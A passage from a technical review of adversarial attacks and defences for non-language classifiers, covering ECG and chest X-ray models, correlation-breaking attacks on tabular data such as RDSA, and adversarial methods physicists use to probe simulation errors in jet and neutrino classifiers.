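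The smoothed examples also tended to survive added noise. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one adversarial trace by adding random noise and smoothing the perturbation again, and the network misclassified all of them. Across the test set, adding noise still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings on which the attack had worked. Kurakin and colleagues had found that blur and noise undo most iterative attacks on photographs. The results probably differ because Han's attack had already searched for perturbations that survive smoothing.

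*ECGadv* (2019) instead replaced the L2 norm with a measure of the perturbation's smoothness. Three cardiologists gave every attacked trace in the test the same label as its original. Most of the changes fell in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists based their labels on the intervals between peaks and attributed the small irregularities to the instrument. In other medical data, such as intensive-care records, the correlated values are different measurements of the same patient, so a perturbation that breaks the correlation doesn't produce a visibly jagged line.

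### Two denoisers for chest X-rays

Finlayson and colleagues hoped that preprocessing designed for medical images would work well, because hospitals take the images in a standardised way. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, tried HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 NIPS contest, on X-rays showing Covid-19, pneumonia or healthy lungs. They computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a VGG-19 network, trained denoisers with the same network, and then tested the denoisers in front of VGG-19 and another classifier, COVID-Net. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

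| Images and denoiser | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no denoiser | 91 | 87 |
| FGSM, no denoiser | 8 | 64 |
| PGD, no denoiser | 8 | 67 |
| Attacked, denoiser trained on pixels | 8 | 64 |
| Attacked, denoiser trained on logits (HGD) | 82 | 33 |
| Attacked, denoiser trained on both | 76 | 38 |

Kansal and colleagues call the first column the white-box setting, meaning that the denoiser was trained with the classifier it protects. In both columns, the attacker did not take the denoiser into account. An earlier attack through HGD reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to zero, so the 82% is weak evidence of accuracy against an attacker who knows of the defence.

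In the second column, the denoiser did more harm than the attack. COVID-Net's F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, was 0.00 for Covid-19, 0.00 for pneumonia and 0.50 for healthy lungs. With equal numbers of the three classes, a network that labels every X-ray healthy would get these scores and an accuracy of 33%. Although HGD had transferred well between ImageNet classifiers in Liao and colleagues' tests, a hospital that replaces its classifier can't assume that its denoiser will keep working.

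Kansal and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean X-rays after denoising. They note that the denoiser trained on logits visibly altered the image, and that including pixels in the training loss reduced the alteration. The logit loss rewards any output that one classifier labels correctly, even if a radiologist could no longer read the X-ray.

Ashraf and colleagues tested an autoencoder for cleaning attacked chest X-rays of children with bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or neither. They trained it on clean images only, then ran it on images altered by FGSM and PGD attacks that did not take the autoencoder into account. Their three classifiers were 82.6–86% accurate on clean images, 28–38% accurate under attack and 31–49% accurate after cleaning. In one case, cleaning reduced accuracy from 37% to 33%.

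Something seems to have gone wrong in these tests. Under FGSM, VGG19 was 38% accurate with a budget of 0.001 (a quarter of a grey level) and 37% accurate with a budget of 0.4 (102 grey levels). Guessing among three classes gives about 33%, and a successful white-box attack should push accuracy far below that. Another table reports the classifiers' weighted average recall on clean images as only 0.33–0.38, although this figure should equal their accuracy. Labels that no longer match their images could explain all of this. Whatever the cause, the gain of up to 16 points is weak evidence that the autoencoder works.

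The damage to clean images is easier to estimate, although Ashraf and colleagues don't report accuracy on them after denoising. The autoencoder's mean squared error on validation images was 0.0173, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The square root of that gives a typical error of about 0.13, or 34 grey levels, which is more than 20 times the second-smallest attack budget, 0.006. Some of the error may be a harmless shift in brightness, but changes of this size could easily hide a faint shadow on a lung. The error was this large even though the autoencoder didn't have to compress the X-ray, since its middle layer holds 100,352 numbers and the X-ray has 50,176 pixels.

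### Purification for models that hospitals train together

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own patients and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers this way on top of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the classifier takes as input.

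Fime and colleagues tested two defences that need no retraining. Test-time counterattack checks an image for signs of attack, then perturbs it again to move its embedding away from where the attack left it. CLIPure leaves the pixels unchanged and adjusts the embedding to make it more like that of a clean image. The attacker had full access to the model at one hospital. They used the same attacks with and without the defences, and describe no attacks computed through the defences themselves.

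The table shows the percentage accuracy under PGD of the model made by averaging the hospitals' weights, which is the simplest way to combine them. On clean images, this model was 90.1% accurate on organs in CT scans, 84.7% on colon tissue and 59.0% on kidney cells.

| Images | Budget | No defence | Counterattack | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | 0.01 | 77.0 | 21.0 | 73.8 |
| Organs | 0.05 | 49.1 | 16.2 | 53.2 |
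| Colon tissue | 0.01 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 39.0 |
| Colon tissue | 0.05 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 19.2 |
| Kidney cells | 0.01 | 3.7 | 32.1 | 3.7 |
| Kidney cells | 0.05 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |

Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences reduce the effect of the attacks and that CLIPure does so more consistently. For this model, CLIPure made little difference, with gains of four to seven points at the larger budget and none on kidney cells. The counterattack scored 32.07% on kidney cells for all four attacks at all three budgets. A model would get that score by putting every cell in the same common class, so it probably doesn't show that the defence worked.

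The iterative attacks were also weaker than their budgets allowed. BIM took ten steps of 0.0006 with a budget of 0.01, so no pixel could move by more than 0.006. FGSM used the whole budget and cut the organ classifier's accuracy to 66.3%, compared with 74.2% under BIM. With properly chosen steps, the iterative attacks would probably have done more damage than FGSM.

Fime and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images with the defences switched on, but their attack success rates allow an estimate. If the success rate is the share of correct predictions that an attack turned into errors, the accuracy before the attack equals the accuracy under attack divided by one minus the success rate. For the organ classifier without a defence, this gives 85–89%, slightly below the true 90.1%, so the method is roughly right. With CLIPure, the estimate is 82–85%, a loss of a few points. With the counterattack,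 it is only 23–27%, which means that the defence itself caused most of the errors on organ images.

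## Perturbations that break correlations between features (2016–2026)

PGD left visible steps in electrocardiograms, but in a table of blood pressures, ages and drug doses, an attack can break correlations just as badly without visible signs. A perturbation budget that limits the change to each feature separately does not prevent this.

### What a limit on each feature misses

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can shift them by (0.5, 0.5) or by (0.5, −0.5). Both shifts have an L2 length of about 0.71, but the second moves the features in opposite directions, whereas in the data they usually rise and fall together.

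The Mahalanobis length tells the two apart by measuring a shift against the spread of the data in the same direction. Its square is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the shift and Σ is the covariance matrix, which for standardised features equals the correlation matrix. For two such features with correlation ρ, this works out as

(δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The squared length of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.05/0.19, or 0.26, and that of (0.5, −0.5) is 0.95/0.19, or 5.0. The first shift changes the sum of the features by 1, about half the sum's standard deviation of 1.95. The second changes their difference by 1, more than twice the difference's standard deviation of 0.45.

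The ratio between the two squared lengths is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). It is 19 here, where ρ is 0.9, and 39 for a correlation of 0.95, which is about what Huang and Mumford's measurements imply for neighbouring pixels. FGSM shifts two pixels in the same direction only if the gradient has the same sign at both.

### Low-variance directions in images

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. In the two-feature example, the first component is the direction in which both features rise together, with a variance of 1.9. The second is the direction in which one rises and the other falls, with a variance of 0.1. Photographs have a few components with large variance and a great many with hardly any.

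Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, claimed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the low-variance principal components. They whitened each image by dividing its coefficient on every component by that coefficient's standard deviation in the training data. The L2 length of a whitened perturbation is its Mahalanobis length, so whitening magnifies the changes that go against the correlations. Their detector measured how widely only the last coefficients varied, such as the 2,500th to the 3,072nd for CIFAR-10.

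The detector had an AUC of 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) against FGSM with a step of 10 grey levels. Against an iterative attack with steps of one level, the AUC was 100% on MNIST and between 92% and 93% on the other two. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their detector by searching for adversarial images with normal coefficients. They found none on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

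Every FGSM digit in their results lay more than ten billion standard deviations from the average clean digit, which should have raised suspicion. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that this happened because pixels at the border of an MNIST image are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so whitening divides by a number close to zero and makes any change there look enormous. An attacker can avoid detection by not changing the border pixels.

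On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural images and those from their own attack. They also broke Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector by changing only the first principal components of an image. Hendrycks and Gimpel's own searches for images that evade the detector therefore failed because the search was weak, not because such images couldn't exist.

A related defence by Bhagoji and colleagues discards the later principal components before classification. Its best version kept 25 of the 784 MNIST components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same kind of network with all 784. But a convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool, and Carlini and Wagner found that putting the same filter in front of a convolutional network did not make it more robust.

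The two sets of CIFAR-10 results are consistent, because FGSM changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed, while Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the perturbation as small as it can. So only some attacks put unusual weight on low-variance components. Even so, researchers have continued to propose detectors based on principal components. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) reports a detection rate of 93.36% for a detector that summarises how much each component contributes to an image.

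### Noise and edges

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the edges in a perturbation match the edges in the picture. FGSM, BIM and PGD perturbations resembled random noise, while those from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack tended to follow the outlines of objects.

Their detector uses CLIP to compare an image with ten phrases such as "An image with noise". The table compares its AUC, in per cent, for attacks on one Tiny-ImageNet classifier with that of a much simpler method that estimates the amount of noise with wavelets.

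| Attack | CLIP detector | Wavelet noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| PGD | 99.7 | 97.4 |
| BIM | 99.4 | 82.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 78.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepFool | 77.6 | 50.1 |

The noise estimate did no better than guessing on the last two attacks. Perturbation size may have contributed as well as shape, because FGSM, PGD and BIM had a budget of 8/255, while the last two searched for the smallest possible perturbations. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

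Noise-like perturbations have a large Mahalanobis length because they change neighbouring pixels almost independently. Yet they barely change the correlation matrix of a whole set of photographs, so inspecting that matrix would hardly reveal the attack. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each moves up or down at random by 8/255, a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours falls only to about 0.935.

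### The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack

An attack from particle physics does the reverse, destroying correlations while leaving each feature's marginal distribution almost intact. Physicists often understand how measured quantities depend on each other better than they understand the distribution of any one of them. Conservation of energy, for example, ties a particle's mass to the momentum of the particles it decays into. Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, wanted classifiers to rely more on such relations, and designed the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA) to produce training examples for that purpose. It works as follows:

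1. Build a fine histogram of every feature over a whole dataset.
2. For the record under attack, choose a set number of features at random.
3. Replace each chosen value with one drawn from that feature's histogram, independently of all the others.
4. Give the new record to the model. If the predicted class has changed, stop and keep the record.
5. Otherwise draw new values for the same features, and give up after 100 tries.

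RDSA needs only the model's predicted class, not its gradients, so it also works on models that an attacker can't differentiate. Each try overwrites the last one instead of improving on it, so RDSA isn't iterative in the way that BIM is. It also has no perturbation budget, so a chosen feature can jump from one end of its range to the other.

Repetition makes this random search effective. If each draw has a 5% chance of changing the prediction, 100 independent draws have a 99.4% chance of changing it at least once. With a 1% chance per draw, the chance over 100 draws is still 63%.

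The more features the attack redraws, the weaker the correlations become. If it redraws 10 of 87, the chance that it changes neither member of a given pair is (77/87) × (76/86), or 78%, so each correlation should fall to roughly 78% of its original value. With 50 features the figure is 18%, and with all 87 it is zero. This estimate ignores the fact that RDSA keeps only the draws that change the prediction. Those draws are not a random sample, so the marginal distributions also shift slightly.

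### Three measures and six tasks

Flek and colleagues define the fooling ratio as the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns into wrong ones. To see how far the attack changes a feature's marginal distribution, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD = √((D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2)

Here p and q are the feature's histograms before and after the attack, and m is their average. D(p‖m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p · log(p/m) over all bins. The distance is 0 for identical histograms. For a feature that is high in half the records and low in the rest, a distance of 0.01 means the share of high values has moved from 50% to about 51.4%, and a distance of 0.1 means it has moved to about 64%.

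The mean correlation change is the average of |Cᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ| over all F² entries, where C and A are the correlation matrices of the clean and attacked records and F is the number of features. If a table has only two features, with a correlation of 0.8, and shuffling reduces it to zero, the two off-diagonal entries change by 0.8, the diagonal doesn't change, and the average is 0.4. In a table with many features, most of them nearly unrelated, the average stays small even if the attack removes every strong correlation.

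They tested RDSA on six tasks, in four of which they left alone the features that take only a few different values.

| Task | Features | Most features redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson decays or background | 8 | 8 |
| Particle jets from top quarks or from W bosons | 87 | 87 |
| Rain tomorrow in Australia | 21 | 9 |
| MNIST digits, flattened into a list | 784 | 560 |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 561 | 548 |
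| Death in intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | 153 | 33 |

MIMIC-IV is a database of hospital records. The version here covers 57,712 intensive-care stays, with vital signs, drugs and diagnoses, and averages the measurements over 24 hours.

The fooling ratio and the mean change in correlation both rose with the number of redrawn features on every task. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was around 0.01 on the two physics tasks and between 0.01 and 0.1 on the weather task. On MIMIC-IV it fell to around 0.01 as the attack redrew more features. Flek and colleagues suggest that the attack needs less extreme values in each feature when it can redraw more of them. Their explanation is consistent with how the attack selects its draws.

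### Comparison with LowProFool

Flek and colleagues compared RDSA with LowProFool, a gradient attack that Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, designed for loan applications. A bank employee would check an applicant's income closely but might ignore the number of pets, so LowProFool tries to make its changes in features that an expert would overlook. It searches for a perturbation r that makes this sum small:

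J(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

The first term is the loss for the class t that the attacker wants. In the second, v ⊙ r multiplies each feature's change by that feature's importance, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. After every gradient step, the attack clips each feature to the range found in the data. It returns the least noticeable successful record.

LowProFool uses correlation only through v, which holds each feature's correlation with the label. The formula ignores correlations among the features, and the clipping treats each feature separately. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists LowProFool among the many tabular attacks that do not support relations between features. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), the records LowProFool produced deviated from the data about as much as those from FGSM and PGD.

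On four credit datasets, LowProFool fooled a neural network on 86–97% of the records. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as those of DeepFool, which succeeded almost every time, but they changed important features less. On one dataset, even when weighted by feature importance, the perturbation was about four times the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, which makes it hard to call imperceptible.

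In Flek and colleagues' tests on the jet classifier, RDSA and LowProFool reached similar fooling ratios, but LowProFool visibly distorted the distributions of some features. Across the tasks, its Jensen–Shannon distance was typically two to ten times that of RDSA. This comparison favours RDSA because RDSA draws its values from the original distributions, while LowProFool is designed to keep the change to each record inconspicuous.

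### Training on shuffled records

Flek and colleagues tested the examples as training data by cutting each training set down, doubling it with artificial records and retraining the model. They compared RDSA with LowProFool and with CTGAN and TVAE, two generative models that produce new table rows. RDSA records kept the labels of the originals.

RDSA examples improved the jet classifier about as much as CTGAN's did, while LowProFool's gave no significant gain. On MIMIC-IV the improvement was smaller, and LowProFool did better than RDSA. On the digits and the activity data, some RDSA settings clearly helped, about as much as LowProFool and more than either generative model. On the Higgs and weather tasks, almost every method made the classifier worse.

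Flek and colleagues also cut the training data most for those last two tasks, keeping 0.5% of the Higgs data and 1.5% of the weather data, compared with 20% to 25% for the other four. They acknowledge that RDSA becomes unstable when data are scarce, because its histograms are then unreliable. The two tasks also had the fewest features, so the experiments can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of having few features.

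Flek and colleagues see the improvements as support for their idea that attention to correlations makes networks more robust. But they measured performance on unaltered test records, so the gains are in ordinary accuracy, not robustness to attack. If a shuffled record keeps its label after the attack has broken the relations among ten features, the network may instead learn to ignore those relations and rely on the other features.

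A contest at ECML-PKDD 2025, a European machine-learning conference, measured accuracy under attack. Entrants had to train a jet classifier that would withstand RDSA examples made with another model. Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) describe their winning entry in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*. They made 50 shuffled copies of every record, with 5 or 10 of the 87 features redrawn, and kept the original labels. They skipped the step of querying a model, which let them produce 15 million examples. An average of four networks trained on these was 88% accurate on clean records and about 72% accurate on attacked ones. They give no figures for the same networks trained without the shuffled records, so it is unclear how much those records helped.

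### When a changed prediction is not an error

RDSA can make large changes, so the usual assumption that the correct class stays the same may not hold. Suppose a classifier has to say whether two pixels match, and each pixel is dark in half of the pictures. If both are dark and the attack redraws the second one, there is a 50% chance that it turns bright. If the classifier then answers "no match", it is correct, but the fooling ratio counts the answer as an error. Flek and colleagues designed RDSA for tasks in which the class depends on a relation between features, and shuffling is most likely to change the true class in those tasks.

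The problem is worst when the attack redraws every feature, as it did in the largest settings on both physics tasks. Only the label then remains from the original record, and it cannot be inferred from the new features. A high fooling ratio in this setting shows only that the model assigns some random records to each class, as any useful classifier might. The flattened digits are close to this case, because redrawing 560 pixels independently would leave specks instead of a numeral.

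*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives an example in which changing a single feature can change the correct decision. If a loan applicant is switched from "employed" to "unemployed", a bank that then rejects the application has not made a mistake.

Other shuffled records may not belong to any class. The MIMIC-IV features include systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure. If the attack redraws them separately, it can produce a record whose diastolic pressure, the lowest between heartbeats, is higher than its systolic peak. No real patient has such readings, so there is no correct prediction to compare with the model's.

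RDSA gives better evidence of a real weakness when it redraws only a few of many features, because the original label is then more likely to still be correct. Confirming that the label is correct requires an independent check. For simulated collisions, physicists could estimate which of the two processes is more likely to produce the shuffled values.

A gradient attack on the same kind of jet classifier avoids most of this doubt. The contest's second task rewarded entrants for changing as many predictions as possible with the smallest perturbations. Stefanopoulos and Voskou won that too, with an attack they describe in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025). The attack raises the loss until the prediction changes, then shrinks the perturbation, and repeats this from many starting points. All 5,000 predictions were originally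 correct, and the attack changed every one with an average L1 distance of only about 0.0012. Perturbations this small are very unlikely to turn one kind of jet into another, so the 100% fooling ratio almost certainly reflects real errors.

### Implausible records in tabular benchmarks

Recent benchmarks have tried to measure how often attacks on tabular data produce records that don't fit the data. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests five gradient-based attacks on four models and eleven datasets. It counts a record as an outlier if the Mahalanobis length of its perturbation exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. With two features and a 5% significance level, the squared length would have to exceed 5.99, so the shift of (0.5, −0.5) in the first example would fall just below the threshold. The table gives the range of outlier rates across the four models,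 in per cent.

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | about 100 | 14–34 | 20–46 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100 | 6–9 | 22–51 |
| Electricity | 60–88 | 2–9 | 12–39 |

Much of this gap comes from perturbation size. FGSM, BIM and PGD could move each feature by up to 30% of its range, while DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack searched for the smallest change that caused a misclassification. Even small changes can be implausible if the features are strongly correlated. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient, these two attacks produced outliers 67–93% of the time.

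On tabular data, FGSM was often about as successful as BIM and PGD, which take multiple steps. Against one transformer model, BIM became less successful as the budget grew, but taking more, smaller steps fixed this. Ballet and colleagues had earlier found that FGSM failed completely on two of their four datasets and concluded that it doesn't suit tabular data. The newer results suggest that their set-up caused the failure.

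An outlier rate based on Mahalanobis length can't capture every rule. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a table where total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. The data have no variance in directions that break this rule, so the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the result depends on how the software handles that. As with the border pixels of MNIST, the software may assign an enormous length to a trivial change or ignore the direction altogether. Checking the sum directly is simpler and more reliable.

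*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an attack designed to preserve correlations between features. It uses the in-distribution success rate, which counts only adversarial records that fool the model and are not outliers. An attack that fools a model on 90% of records but turns 95% of those into outliers would score 4.5%.

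Attacks that ignore the relations between features can also make a model look safer than it is. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested more than 200 models on five datasets. One dataset records the survival of 91,713 intensive-care patients and has 31 rules linking its features. Five ordinarily trained networks were 72% to 80% accurate on clean patient records, but their accuracies ranged from 5% to 61% under an attack that obeyed the rules. Across the datasets, an ordinarily trained model's robustness to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict its robustness to attacks that obeyed them. A system that checks its inputs would reject a record that breaks a rule, so an attack that produces many such records can miss the valid ones that would have fooled the model.

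## Perturbations that keep correlations intact (2019–2026)

RDSA weakens the correlations between features, so comparing correlation matrices may reveal it. Particle physicists routinely make this comparison. Nobody is trying to fool their classifiers, but they train them on simulated collisions, which never match real ones exactly. An error in the simulation could pass the usual checks and still change the classifier's output on real data. Physicists have started using adversarial attacks to estimate how much damage such an error could do.

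### What the usual checks can miss

Simulated events are labelled with the process that produced them and real events aren't, so physicists train a classifier on simulation and then apply it to data. To check the simulation, they compare it with real data in a control region, a part of the data that should contain almost none of the signal they are looking for. They compare the marginal distribution of each feature and usually the correlations between pairs of features. They then use the simulation to predict what happens in the signal region. Known flaws in the simulation enter the final result as systematic uncertainties, which don't shrink just because the experiment records more events.

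An example shows how these checks can fail. Suppose an event has three features, a, b and c, each either 1 or −1. In signal events the product abc is always 1, and the four possible combinations are equally common: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each feature is 1 half the time, and every pair has a correlation of zero. In background events the product is always −1, but the marginal distributions and correlations are the same.

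A classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by multiplying the features. If the simulation gets the sign of c wrong in every event, the classifier will get every real event wrong, and comparing marginal distributions or pairwise correlations will not show why. Real simulations are much better, but deep networks outperform simpler methods partly by using relations among many features at once, and those relations are the hardest to check.

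### Nachman and Shimmin's demon

Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, imagined a demon that alters each collision before the detector records it, to confuse the classifier as much as possible while staying hard to notice. They tested the idea on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. The signal was jets from Z bosons, and the background was ordinary quark and gluon jets. A low-level network used the momentum and direction of up to 64 parts of each jet, about 200 numbers, and had an AUC of 0.88. A high-level network used only four summary features, such as the jet's mass, and had an AUC of 0.79.

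They measured the damage by the change in discovery significance, which is roughly S/√B for S expected signal events and B expected background events. A classifier that keeps a fraction p of the signal and q of the background multiplies the significance by p/√q. For example, keeping 50% of the signal and 4% of the background multiplies it by 0.5/√0.04 = 2.5.

Their first attack was a ten-step version of FGSM that changed each momentum by at most about 1% and each angle by at most 0.01. It made signal jets look like background and cut the significance by about 30% for both networks. However, they altered only the signal and did not try to pass the physicists' checks.

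The second attack was more realistic. Nachman and Shimmin trained another network to alter both signal and background jets, with a slightly larger limit of 0.02. The training loss rewarded making signal jets look like background and penalised changes to the mass, momentum or classifier score of background jets. In the control region, the distributions of all three quantities still agreed with the original simulation to within statistical error, but the significance was about 25% lower than expected for the low-level network and 15% lower for the high-level one. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so an experiment would need about 1.8 times as many collisions to make up for a 25% loss.

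The low-level network became more vulnerable as it trained. When Nachman and Shimmin stopped its training once it matched the high-level network's performance, the attack hardly affected it, except with some random starting weights. The accuracy it gained beyond that point therefore seems to have come from information that small changes can easily disturb.

This attack limited how much each individual jet could change. Nachman and Shimmin pointed out that physicists can only check distributions over many jets, and suggested that a more general attack could change individual jets a lot as long as those distributions stayed the same. Later work followed both approaches.

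### MiniFool and measurement error

Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, judged a change to an event by how plausible it is as a measurement error. MiniFool searches for the perturbed event x′ that minimises

λ = η + β(f − g)²

η = average over all features of ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Here σᵢ is the measurement uncertainty of feature i, and f is the network's score on x′ for the class it originally predicted. The target score g is usually 0 and the weight β is usually 1. The first term penalises implausible changes, and the second penalises leaving the prediction as it was.

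With these settings, the unperturbed event has an objective value of at most 1, because η is 0 and f can't exceed 1. A better solution must therefore have η below 1, so the root-mean-square change stays within one standard deviation. A single feature can still change by more. In a 784-pixel digit, one pixel could in principle change by nearly 28 standard deviations if the others stayed the same.

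MiniFool also multiplies every uncertainty by an attack parameter, s. Doubling s reduces the penalty for the same change to a quarter. Physicists can measure the robustness of each event's classification by raising s until the prediction flips. This works even on real events whose true class is unknown.

Flek and colleagues developed MiniFool for IceCube, a neutrino detector of 5,160 light sensors buried in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024, IceCube reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with an expected background of 0.5 events. One selection step used a network to separate tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, based on images of the light recorded by three strings of sensors. For MiniFool, Flek and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 10% in each non-zero pixel.

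One of the seven candidates flipped at s = 1. The other six flipped only at around s = 10, which corresponds to measurement errors of about 100% and is experimentally ruled out. Simulated electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos usually flipped at s = 1 or below, so the candidate that flipped at s = 1 may well be background. One background event would be unsurprising, because an expected background of 0.5 events gives a 39% chance of at least one.

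The same pattern appeared with DeepJet, a network that the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) uses to identify jets from bottom quarks. Among 200 jets that it had confidently labelled as bottom-quark jets, the wrong labels flipped sooner than the right ones. The values of s have no physical meaning in this test, because Flek and colleagues lacked realistic uncertainties for the network's more than 600 inputs and assigned the same uncertainty to all of them.

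MiniFool doesn't explicitly protect correlations. Its formula for η treats measurement errors as independent. Flek and colleagues note that a covariance matrix could replace the separate uncertainties, which would make η a squared Mahalanobis length. MiniFool also handles one event at a time, so it can push the same feature in the same direction in every event and visibly shift the overall distribution.

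### CONSERVAttack and whole-dataset statistics

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, introduced CONSERVAttack, which limits changes to the statistics of the whole dataset instead of changes to each event. It works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for every event and keep only the signs.
2. For each feature, list candidate changes of different sizes in the direction that raises the loss.
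3. Calculate how much each candidate would alter the dataset's histograms and correlation matrix.
4. Make the change with the lowest cost, or no change if every candidate exceeds a set limit.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, normally leaving alone any event that already fools the classifier.

The cost is

L = αD_JS + βΔ_F

Δ_F = ‖C′ − C‖_F / ‖C‖_F

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the histograms before and after the change, and C and C′ are the correlation matrices. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On the Higgs task, α was 4 and β was 1. The cost function has no term for fooling the classifier because step 2 produces only changes that should raise the loss.

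Bechtle and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, training a new network for each of ten runs. On the Higgs task, which separates Higgs boson events from background using 30 features, the mean fooling ratio was 0.89. D_JS was below 0.02 in all but one run, and Δ_F stayed below 0.2. On the second task, which used 87 features of jets from top-quark pairs and W-boson pairs, the mean fooling ratio was 0.675, with a D_JS of 0.045 and a Δ_F of 0.182.

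They describe these changes as within the expected statistical uncertainties, but they judged this by eye from the plots. On the jet task, the 87 diagonal entries of the correlation matrix are all 1, so ‖C‖_F is at least √87, or about 9.3. A Δ_F of 0.182 then means the root-mean-square change in the other entries is at least 0.02. In a sample of 100,000 events, chance would typically move a correlation by only about 0.003, so a formal test would probably detect the attack.

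Physicists tolerate larger disagreements than chance alone would produce. Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, say that data and simulation typically agree to within 10–20%. For a feature that is high in half the events and low in the rest, a D_JS of 0.045 means that the share of high values moves from 50% to about 56%, a relative change of 13%. The perturbations could therefore pass a typical check even though they are large enough to measure.

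Bechtle and colleagues also tried a version closer to a real analysis, constraining the perturbations only in a control region with low reconstructed mass. The attack could change events freely in the signal region, where physicists would not yet have looked at the data. The fooling ratio was close to 1 in the signal region and nearly 0.8 overall, while D_JS in the control region was about 0.05.

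The changes are easier to hide when the data has many features. On a toy dataset with two features, the fooling ratio was just 0.354 and the marginal distributions changed visibly.

A stricter version replaced ordinary correlation with distance correlation, which is zero only if two features are independent. This lowered the fooling ratio, but the calculation is so slow that the test used only a few thousand events. Checking every pair this way still wouldn't catch the sign error in the example with a, b and c, because any two of those features are independent and the error shows up only when all three are checked together.

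### PGD within the measurement uncertainties

Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, objected that earlier attacks could produce events that no realistic error would cause. Their version of PGD limits each feature to a few standard deviations of its measurement error:

σᵢ = fᵢ|xᵢ|

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ N · σᵢ

In the main test, the fraction fᵢ was 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles, and N was 3. A particle with a momentum of 50 GeV has a σ of 1 GeV, so the attack can change its momentum to any value between 47 and 53 GeV.

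With zᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/σᵢ, the attack maximises

J(x′, y) − λ₁χ² − λ₂ · (average of zᵢ²)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The χ² term penalises visible changes to the marginal distributions, and the last term penalises large changes to individual events. Each step is

x′ ← Π[x′ + α · exp(−zᵢ²/2) · sign(gradient)]

where the exponential applies separately to each feature and Π clips every feature back to its permitted range. The exponential shortens the steps as a feature moves away from its measured value. At one standard deviation a step is 61% of its full length, at two it is 14%, and at three it is only 1%. Most changes therefore stay small even though the limit is three standard deviations.

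The zᵢ² penalty does not by itself discourage shifts in one direction, although Flek and colleagues credit it with doing so. Moving every event up by one standard deviation incurs the same penalty as moving half of them up and half down, so the χ² term has to prevent a shared shift. No term directly preserves the correlations, but the perturbations are small enough that the correlation matrix hardly changes.

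The uncertainty model is also crude for angles. A particle at 3 radians gets 30 times the allowance of one at 0.1 radians, even though physicists choose the zero direction for the angle around the beam arbitrarily.

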